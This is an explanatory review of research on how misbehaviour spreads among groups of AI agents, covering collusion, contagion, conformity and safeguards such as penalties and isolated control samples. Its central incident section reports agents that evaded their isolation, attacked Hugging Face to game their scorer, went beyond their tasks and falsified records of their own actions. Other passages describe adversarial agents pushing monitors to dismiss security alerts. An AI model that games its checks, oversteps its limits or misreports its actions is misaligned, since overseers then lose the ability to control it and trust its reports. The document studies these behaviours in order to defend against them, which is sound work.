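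A model that recognises a public goods game might play it the way textbooks describe. A model's ability to name an experiment when asked does not prove that recognising it changes how the model plays, but there is some evidence that it can. In one study that *The PIMMUR Principles* reproduced, models chose friends and enemies in a way that matched a well-known theory of social balance. When the researchers hid the cues that revealed the theory, the match fell by 26 percentage points.

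How agents learn of their peers' choices also matters. In one experiment, models read how many others had chosen each answer to a question, and many then changed their own answers. A reproduction replaced these totals with a group discussion, and the odds of a model changing its answer were about a third lower, equivalent to a drop from, say, 40% to 30%. Han and colleagues' agents also read a total after each round, so collusion might spread less readily among agents that have to infer their peers' choices from conversation.

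*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly addresses claims about human society, and only part of its criticism applies to research on the agents themselves. It faults studies for using many copies of one model because people are more varied, but companies may well deploy thousands of copies of the same assistant. It accepts telling agents to be selfish, as Willis and colleagues did, when the aim is to learn how selfish agents behave. The recognition problem remains, because an assistant that recognizes it is playing a game may act differently when it handles real money. Pilgrim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving their agents only arithmetic.

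### The same group result from different decisions

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on a network. Each agent saw what its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round. The prompts labelled the choices green and brown instead of cooperation and defection to make the game harder to recognise.

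The models behaved very differently. Llama 4 came closest to the human results, with cooperation falling early and then levelling off. The researchers had picked it from nine models because it matched people at group level, so that match is weaker evidence than it looks. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and Llama 4 agents in 29.1%. Individual people varied much more than individual agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively.

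The decision rules also differed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how a player's likelihood of cooperating depended on its last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated. For players on the grid that had just defected, the model's response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data, but the decision rules still did not match.

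A group's results are therefore weak evidence of how its members make choices. Collusion can rise in the same way after an early success whether the agents are copying high earners, following the majority or estimating their chances. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues related each choice to how many neighbours had cooperated. Their agents also saw what each neighbour earned, so a similar analysis could compare agents whose neighbours had made the same choices but earned different amounts. If the agents tended to make the choice that had earned more, that would be much more direct evidence of success-based copying than a rising rate of collusion.

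## Does misconduct also spread without visible success?

A behaviour can spread through a group of language-model agents even when no agent can see who is doing well. An agent may give in to a majority, accept an argument or carry out a peer's request. Agents built on the same model may also arrive at the same behaviour separately. Developers cannot identify the cause from the spread alone, and the cause matters because hiding scores would slow the copying of successful agents but do little about the other causes.

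### A test that separates the channels

Suppose an agent can keep or break a rule, and first reads a record of what ten peers did. Researchers could change one feature of the record at a time:

| Comparison | What stays the same | A rise in rule-breaking points to |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers earned 12 and the others 8, instead of the reverse | Five rule-breakers, no reasons given | Success-based copying |
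| Eight rule-breakers instead of two | Everyone earned 10, no reasons given | Conformity |
| Rule-breakers give reasons instead of none | Five rule-breakers, everyone earned 10 | Persuasion |

Everyone earns the same in the second comparison because adding well-paid rule-breakers to the record would also add evidence that breaking the rule pays. The agent should know its own odds in advance, unlike the agents in the collusion experiments. Another run with an empty record would show how often the agent breaks the rule without any peers, for example because of its training. None of the experiments below includes all of these comparisons.

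### Contagion in conversation

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play over 3,500 games in groups of three. The games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, which all set private gain or safety against cooperation. In each of five rounds, the players exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

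The players differed only in their system prompts. The default prompt described a competitive game player. The benevolent prompt described one who also valued honesty and the well-being of others, and the malicious prompt told the player to win by any means, including deception. Some groups had three default players, while mixed groups had one player of each kind.

To measure contagion, Chang and colleagues gave the default player a questionnaire before and after the game. It had 1,000 yes/no questions for each of 12 traits, and a trait's score was the share of answers that matched it. Four of the traits were antisocial: Machiavellianism, psychopathy, a belief that the ends justify the means, and willingness to manipulate people. The table shows the average change across these four scores, in percentage points. The last two columns are for mixed groups in which the researchers also intervened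 before every turn.

| Model | Three default players | Mixed group | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt repeated and traits reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +33.5 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +42.0 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +8.5 | −15.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial even in groups without a malicious player, so competition or a long conversation can produce part of the effect. The best estimate of contagion is the additional change in mixed groups, which was about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, but less than 2 for the other two models. This comparison is imperfect because the mixed groups contained a benevolent player as well as a malicious one.

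The study does not show why Llama changed. Players saw the result of every round and a running total of everyone's points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none, so a malicious player could easily take the lead. The default player might have imitated the malicious player because it was winning, picked up the tone of its messages, or become less trusting after being betrayed. Hiding the scores in some games and removing the chat in others would help separate these explanations. The questionnaire measures how a model answers questions about itself, which may not predict what it does in its next task.

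Repeating the system prompt made matters worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the prompt leaves out traits the model has without instruction, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation may be that the default prompt opens by calling the model a competitive game player, and repeating the prompt emphasises this.

Their alternative, steering with implicit traits, identifies the traits on which a model scores above 85% before the game. During the game, it repeats the system prompt and adds statements that express those traits, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect. By the researchers' criteria, this worked better than repeating the prompt alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. It removed DeepSeek's antisocial shift and reduced Llama's from 35 points to 10. Developers can use it without access to a model's weights.

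However, the added statements come from the same collection as the questionnaire, so some of the improvement may reflect a model agreeing with the kind of sentence it has just read. The method also reinforces whatever traits a model starts with, so it would not improve one that was already antisocial.

### Agreement without a leader

In the naming game, two agents each choose a word. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, so neither agent can do better than its partner. Each agent remembers its recent encounters, and the same population keeps playing in random pairs until it settles on one word.

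In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated this game with four models and eleven pairs of words. To make large groups practical to simulate, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then ran the simulations using these probabilities.

In groups of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where none existed. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

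The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. A few random choices at the start can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight bias in how every agent responds to its memories decides it instead. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

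Choosing a word is not misconduct, but the same process could affect choices that matter more. A developer who tests one agent, or even a group of five, could miss a bias that appears reliably among thousands of copies.

### A minority that never gives way

Ashery and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that a group playing the naming game can develop a bias that none of its members has alone. They also found that a committed minority, whose members always choose the same word, can overturn an established convention. Success-based copying would work against such a minority, because while the old convention holds, the minority's members fail to match almost everyone they meet and so earn less than the rest.

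In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested committed minorities in a task more relevant to safety. Twelve agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, monitored a computer system. They met in random pairs, and each decided whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. Neither saw the other's current choice, but each remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

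The experiment tests which choice a group settles on and how far a minority can move the group. It does not show that models conform without being told to, because the prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners. The alert in the main experiment was also borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong.

Magistrali and Shani wanted to predict the effect of an attack from the group's behaviour beforehand. From the honest rounds, they estimated *g*(*d*), the probability that an agent dismisses the alert when it remembers *d* dismissals by its last five partners. If honest agents dismiss at a rate *m* and *k* of the *N* agents are adversaries, the chance that a partner dismisses is about

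φ = ((*N* − *k*) · *m* + *k*) / *N*

With four adversaries among 12 agents and *m* at 65%, this chance is 77%. The forecast is the value of *m* that reproduces itself:

*m* = Σ P(*d*) · *g*(*d*)

Here P(*d*) is the probability of *d* dismissals in five independent encounters, each with probability φ. Magistrali and Shani fixed these forecasts before they ran the attacks:

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate | Standard deviation across runs |
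|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% | 3.4 points |

The forecasts were within one percentage point each time. With only four runs per row, the measured average for five adversaries is uncertain by a couple of points, so some of this accuracy may be luck. Results from attacks with similar numbers of adversaries had also influenced the choice of forecasting model. Even so, the forecasts suggest that developers could estimate a group's vulnerability before anyone attacks it. Tests of single agents would not have been enough. A lone agent dismissed two alerts at rates only 4 percentage points apart, but the gap was 28 points in honest groups that saw only one another's choices.

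The agents' arguments mattered as well as their numbers. For one alert, an attack raised dismissals by 21 points on average when honest agents saw only one another's choices, but lowered them by 2 points when they could also read one another's reasons. The effect was in the same direction in all eight pairs of runs, but in other tests visible reasons did not reliably prevent adversaries from taking over.

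When the researchers replaced six of the adversaries with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, average dismissals returned close to their original level. In the fitted model, any gap between two starting rates shrinks by at least 9.6% with each update, so the group can settle at only one level. This is less certain for the agents themselves, because the margin of error includes values at which gaps would not shrink. A convention in the naming game should be harder to undo, since agents that remember only one word keep choosing it.

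### Traits in the training data

Agents can also come to share a trait without seeing one another display it. One form of this is what Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning, which Chang and colleagues summarise as a teacher model passing a trait to a student model through training data that never mention the trait. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to prompts and found that hidden cues can spread a bias from one agent to another without any training.

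A student could therefore learn misconduct even if every mention of it were removed from the data. The three comparisons above would also miss a trait acquired in training, because such a trait does not depend on what peers earn, how many there are or what they argue. The run with an empty record might reveal it, if the trait affects behaviour in that situation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents used this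 message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they wanted to trick the program scoring their work. They hoped to find information about that program at Hugging Face. Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. One agent then confirmed that it had gained some access, and participation rose to over 90% within hours.

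This looks like success-based copying, although the agents saw a technical success and not a higher score. By July 13, when the period under investigation ended, they had found no general way to trick the scorer. The agents also learned from the news about a method that worked, so an agent that considered only its own prospects had a new reason to join. At about the same time, another agent posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Because the evidence of success, the new opportunity and the invitation arrived almost together, their effects cannot be separated by timing alone.

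The agents' written reasoning gives some further evidence. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason allowed for each:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts at the tasks.
- 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or return a favour.

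Only a quarter of the agents therefore cited direct instruction as a reason, although general appeals on the board may have influenced more. The classification had no category for agents that joined because others had, so it cannot measure conformity. At least one agent did reason this way. It acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

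Persuasion is easier to see in another of the group's projects. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their chances of passing, after peers told them the results would help hundreds of others. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but eventually agreed after other agents urged it to. Copying high earners cannot easily explain this, because volunteering did not offer an agent a better score.

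The agents' shared training probably matters too. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, quoted in CyberScoop, described the internal model as trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. In the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. In its account of the incident, OpenAI also says it lets models delegate work to other agents in some training and evaluation samples. A model with this training might accept work from a peer more readily than other models would.

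Some of the agents' behaviour clearly did not begin with a peer's example. Many were already looking for ways to cheat when they found the message board. The agent that founded the main board did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that found the board were a small minority, and they were probably more inclined to explore than most. The 90% participation rate may therefore overstate how readily a typical agent would have joined.

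Training alone cannot explain why participation jumped when it did. Most plausibly, training and impossible tasks left many agents ready to cheat and cooperate, and they then joined this particular attack because they learned of a method that worked. This is an inference, because the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. For most of those 100 agents, the evidence better suggests that they adopted a tactic, not a goal. They were already trying to get past the scorer, and the attack was a new way to do it. The agents that gave up their own chances in order to help the group are closer to having adopted a new goal.

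In a few cases, Wijk and colleagues could trace copying more directly. One agent inspected a peer's mailbox minutes after the peer had created it, noted that a mailbox would hold fewer messages to search through, and made its own. A technique for falsifying records of the agents' own actions spread to about 7% of the agents in the dataset. At least three agents seem to have found a similar technique earlier, but few others took it up. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the version that spread may have done so because it came with instructions and reusable code, although errors in their reconstructed timings could also explain the difference. A behaviour's spread may therefore depend partly on how easily other agents can reuse it, regardless of the reward it brings.

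These findings depend heavily on AI analysis, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not check the classification of reasons in detail, and they say Sol may have described the agents' motives too charitably.

Replaying the decision to join would give stronger evidence. Researchers could take an agent's transcript up to just before it read about the attack and then vary the next message, which might report a success, say that hundreds had joined, or ask for help. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it, so Wijk and colleagues could not test it this way. The experiment might still be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol.

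## When does copying make agents safer, and what can keep it selective?

Copying can also prevent harm, because an agent that watches a co-player doesn't have to make every mistake itself. In Goal Cycle with three tiles, an agent that finds the order alone loses 0.75 points on average, because half of all guesses at the second tile are wrong, and each wrong guess loses 1.5 points. If 100 agents in the same world each did this, they would lose about 75 points in total. If one explored while the other 99 watched, the group's total loss would average 0.75 points, all of it borne by the explorer.

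Ndousse and colleagues mention two earlier self-driving car projects. In one, a car copied human drivers when it was very uncertain what to do. In the other, a car used other cars' movements to judge, for instance, whether there was a pedestrian it could not see. Both projects gave the learner privileged information about the other cars.

Agents can also learn rules from one another about what not to do. This is most useful when harm is hard to trace to its cause, or when it falls on someone other than the agent that caused it.

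### Learning what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that copy their group's pattern of punishment. The agents see only a public record of each time one agent could have punished another, and whether it did. They do not need to see one another's rewards, which success-based copying would require.

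Each agent has a classifier, a separate network that learns from this record to predict whether the group would punish the agent now in view. An agent gets a bonus for punishing someone the classifier predicts the group would punish. If it punishes anyone else, it gets a penalty, which is twice the bonus in most of the experiments. It gets nothing if it doesn't punish. Agents therefore have a reason to punish what others punish and to avoid doing those things themselves.

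Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games. In the first, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All agents do better if the group settles on one colour, but each has an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the second game, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, agents show the colour of what they last planted or cleaned and tend to turn grey after eating, so free-riders are easy to spot. An agent can zap another to freeze it for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

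On average, over 20 runs of the first game and 10 of the second, agents with the classifier coordinated more on one colour or one kind of pollution than agents that used the same learning algorithm without it. They also earned more, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. They zapped about as much as the other agents in the first game and more in the second, so the benefit must have come from whom they zapped.

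The same mechanism can establish a bad rule. The classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training, and some groups settled on blue berries even though every agent would have been better off with red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their design might select only harmful norms in some games, and that enforcement takes effort that may not be worthwhile. By the same logic, a group that started punishing agents for reporting faults could pass on that rule.

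They also had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose at first, then fell. This may be because once punishment has stopped a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and no longer identifies it as something the group disapproves of. But once the classifier stops learning, it cannot adapt if a norm changes. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar concern about robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories, which may preserve norms that people have since abandoned.

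### A pointless rule that helped

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies a harm that agents can hardly discover on their own. The agents collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect 100 steps later, cutting the value of every further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and cannot easily tell which one was responsible.

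The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, an agent that ate a poisonous berry was marked by a colour change that the other agents could see, and they could profit by punishing it. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect. Punishing always took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target, but an agent that punished a marked target got 35 points back, for a net gain of 15. Punishing was therefore profitable only if more than 20/35, or 57%, of an agent's targets were marked.

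Agents did better when the poisonous berry was taboo. Surprisingly, they learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably when the harmless berry was also taboo. The preprint reports that this benefit appeared in the middle stages of learning, while the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), reports that the second taboo improved overall returns.

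Köster and colleagues' explanation is that the pointless rule gives agents more practice at punishing. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random breaks a taboo with one berry in 24 when there is a single taboo, and with one in 12 when there are two. The second taboo therefore gives other agents more marked agents to practise aiming at. Once they punish reliably, avoiding the poisonous berry benefits an agent at once, even if it has never connected the berry with the poison.

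These agents learned from their own rewards and punishments, and nothing in the design required them to copy. The researchers chose the taboos, marked every offender correctly and rewarded the punishers. The experiment therefore shows that a norm can protect agents from a danger they do not understand, provided that somebody has put the right information into it. The agents cannot tell the useful taboo from the pointless one, so they would probably comply with a harmful taboo as well. Each successful punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off.

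The classifier in Vinitsky and colleagues' agents judges a single image, so it can learn only norms that have a visible sign, such as an agent's colour. A more flexible agent would work out the principle behind a set of punishments and apply it to new cases. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* investigates whether people can do this after watching others punish.

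### Training with partners that are sometimes wrong

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* proposes training the sphere agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with other objectives, to stop it from following anti-experts. The paper hypothesizes that the agent would then learn what to copy from each expert and when to explore for itself.

Shah and colleagues tested the general idea on the coin game, in which agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. They widened the range of coin positions used in training in steps of 10% of the level's length, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. Agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level (three positions) also collected coins placed anywhere else. An agent that just ran to the end would now sometimes miss the coin during training, so the reward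 distinguished collecting the coin from reaching the end.

More varied training also helped the agents that collected too many shields. When they trained on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25, their training included periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Both cases are easier than the sphere task. The researchers knew which feature had been constant in training, and the agents could see the coin or the absence of monsters. A sphere agent can't tell that a bot is wrong until the agent has lost a point, and it must then find the order another way. Some evidence from agents that learn from others is encouraging. Borsa and colleagues' learner chose the opposite fruit to its teacher when their rewards conflicted in training, and Cook and colleagues' agents improved more over the generations when their training experts were sometimes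 wrong. But neither experiment required an agent to distinguish good partners from bad ones.

A direct test would train several copies of the sphere agent with different shares of anti-experts, then pair them with a kind of bad partner that none had met. If each training bot was either always right or always wrong, one correct step after the first sphere would rule out an always-wrong bot, and an agent that had learned this could trust the bot for the rest of the episode. If the bot then switched to a wrong route, as it did in one of DeepMind's demonstrations, the agent would never have trained with such a partner and might attribute the lost points to its own mistakes.

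Shah and colleagues see this as a core difficulty because developers have to anticipate every kind of variety that matters. They cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler.

Bad partners also make copying harder to learn. If a share *f* of the bots are anti-experts, an agent that follows every bot earns 1 − 2*f* points per sphere on average. This is 0.8 points at *f* = 10% but zero at 50%, so a beginner then has no reason to pay attention to bots. Cook and colleagues saw something similar when their experts were too unreliable. It might therefore work better to introduce bad partners only after an agent has learned to follow good ones.

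### Leaving a guide when points fall

An agent could also monitor its own reward and return to exploring when following goes badly. Developers can build in a rule for this or hope that training produces one. A simple rule is to leave a guide after losing a point on several visits in a row. The table shows how often an agent would leave a useful guide within 20 visits, not counting the first sphere. It assumes that visits are independent and an agent with a perfect guide still loses a point on 5% of visits through its own mistakes.

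| Lost points in a row before leaving | Points lost to an anti-expert | Chance of leaving a perfect guide | Chance of leaving a guide that is worth following but loses a point on 20% of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 4% | 49% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2% | 11% |

When each loss is only one point, waiting for a third loss before dropping a guide does little harm and avoids most false alarms. But if one mistake could destroy a robot, the agent could not safely wait, and it would have to give up many good guides to avoid a bad one. PsiPhi-Learning offers a more refined check by evaluating each co-player's policy by the learner's own reward before using it.

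The agent must also know what to do once it stops following a co-player. The fully trained sphere agent cannot find the correct order alone, so leaving its co-player would limit its losses but not solve the task. Practice without experts can teach an agent to act on its own, as it did for the novice in Goal Cycle.

A reward check works only if harm soon lowers the agent's own reward. An agent that copied a co-player eating poisonous berries would get 4 points immediately and see no sign of harm for 100 steps. An agent that took the shortcut from the population example would see its score rise above everyone else's. In both cases, the agent would pass the check and continue.

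### Changing what counts as success

The shortcut spread because its users were always 0.2 ahead of other agents, while the damage fell on everyone alike. A penalty on users can reverse this. If *F* is the penalty, *d* the chance that the developers catch a user and *e* the chance that they wrongly penalise a non-user, the user's average lead becomes

0.2 − *F* · (*d* − *e*)

If this is negative, agents that copy in proportion to payoffs will abandon the shortcut. With perfect detection and no errors, any penalty above 0.2 is enough. The table shows what happens with a penalty of 0.5 if 1% of agents use the shortcut at the start.

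| Users caught | Non-users wrongly penalised | User's average lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +0.2 | Half the population uses it after 23 time units |
| 30% | 0% | +0.05 | Half uses it after 92 time units |
| 50% | 0% | −0.05 | The shortcut dies out |
| 50% | 15% | +0.025 | Half uses it after 184 time units |

A weak penalty slows the spread without stopping it, and false accusations can undo a penalty that would otherwise work.

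Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets provide some evidence that penalties change what spreads. With fines for wrong answers, accuracy ended higher than in the control condition, but with charges for length it collapsed, so a poorly chosen penalty can do harm. Leaving enforcement to the agents is also unreliable, since only the populations of Claude benefited when Vallinder and Hughes tried it.

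A penalty that makes the shortcut unprofitable on average can still fail if agents copy the top scorer. If developers have a 50% chance of catching each agent that uses the shortcut, and ten agents use it, the chance that at least one escapes is 99.9%. An agent that escapes scores 0.2 more than every honest agent, so an observer that copies the highest earner will copy the shortcut. To prevent this, developers could show agents the average result of each behaviour instead of individual scores.

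A penalty also favors versions of the shortcut that are harder to detect. Suppose some agents find a version that the developers catch only 10% of the time. Its users lead by 0.15 on average, and it can spread to half the population in about 31 time units, even though the original version is dying out. The developers therefore have to keep improving their detection method.

Developers could hide scores altogether, but agents would then find it harder to recognise good examples, and harmful behaviour could still spread in other ways.

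### Limiting whom agents observe

Separating agents into groups can keep a harmful behaviour where it started, but only if agents very rarely observe other groups, because a behaviour copied from one group can then spread within the next. Suppose everyone in one large group uses the shortcut and nobody in a second group does. If one in every 100 observations in the second group is of an agent in the first, half the second group will use the shortcut after about 23 time units. Reducing that to one in 10,000 only doubles the delay, to about 46 time units.

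Agents may also find their own way around a barrier, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. Even completely separated groups could discover the same shortcut independently, especially if all their agents are copies of one model.

The barriers also limit the spread of useful behaviour. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from punishments they had seen themselves, the groups earned less than with a public record of punishments, though still more than groups without the classifier. Separating agents can therefore weaken the norms that would have restrained a harmful behaviour.

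Developers could instead keep a random sample of agents away from all the others. This would help them detect a spreading behaviour, though it would not stop the spread. If 2% of the isolated agents rewrite a program's tests and 40% of the connected ones do, contact between agents is probably responsible. If both figures are 40%, the training or the task is the more likely cause. The isolated agents lose the benefits of copying, so developers would want a sample no larger than the comparison requires.

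### Keeping several goals open

A training reward can fit more than one goal, so an agent could keep several candidate goals and ask a person when they conflict. Shah and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. The user strongly prefers non-stop flights, and also likes cheap flights and dislikes night flights. The assistant has seen her twice choose a non-stop night flight. Those choices also fit a user who likes expensive night flights, and the assistant happens to learn that goal. An assistant that kept both goals could ask her whether she wanted a cheap daytime flight or an expensive night flight, since the goals favor different ones.

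For the sphere agent, the candidates would be "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "imitate the bot". Both lead to the same actions as long as the bot's order is correct. If the agent loses a point while following an anti-expert bot, the first candidate favours trying another sphere and the second favours continuing to follow the bot, so the agent would stop and ask.

Training several networks on the same task, known as an ensemble, is one way to obtain several candidates. If each network had an independent 10% chance of learning the intended goal, at least one would learn it 41% of the time in an ensemble of five and 88% of the time in an ensemble of 20. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because the networks share the same data and tend towards similar solutions. If they all learn to imitate the bot, they will agree with one another and follow the anti-expert without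 asking anyone.

Requiring unanimity can also make an agent too cautious, as Shah and colleagues point out. If each of ten networks independently raises a needless objection to 2% of choices, the agent will stop for 18% of choices, and with 50 networks it will stop for 64%. Developers can instead weight the candidates by plausibility, but the result may then depend heavily on the initial weights they choose. In either case, the person has to know the answer. A user knows which flight she prefers, but she may not know the order of the spheres or whether a shortcut will damage something months later.

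### Matching safeguards to harms

The safeguards differ mainly in the kinds of harm they can catch:

| Harm from copying | Most useful safeguard | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The copier loses reward at once | Varied partners and a reward check | A new kind of partner, or an agent that cannot explore alone |
| The copier loses reward much later | A taboo or an immediate penalty | Nobody has traced the harm to its cause |
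| Everyone shares the damage | A penalty on those who cause it | Poor detection, or agents that copy the top scorer |
| Users disagree with the goal the agent has learned | Several candidate goals and a person to ask | All the candidates contain the same mistake |

Varied partners and a reward check work best together, because bad partners in training give an agent a reason to learn the check, and the check limits the damage from unfamiliar partners. Neither helps against a behaviour that benefits the copier and harms others. That requires a penalty, which developers can add only once someone notices the harm. Until then, limits on observation can only slow the spread, but developers may be able to use isolated agents to see that a behaviour is spreading between agents before they know whether it is harmful.
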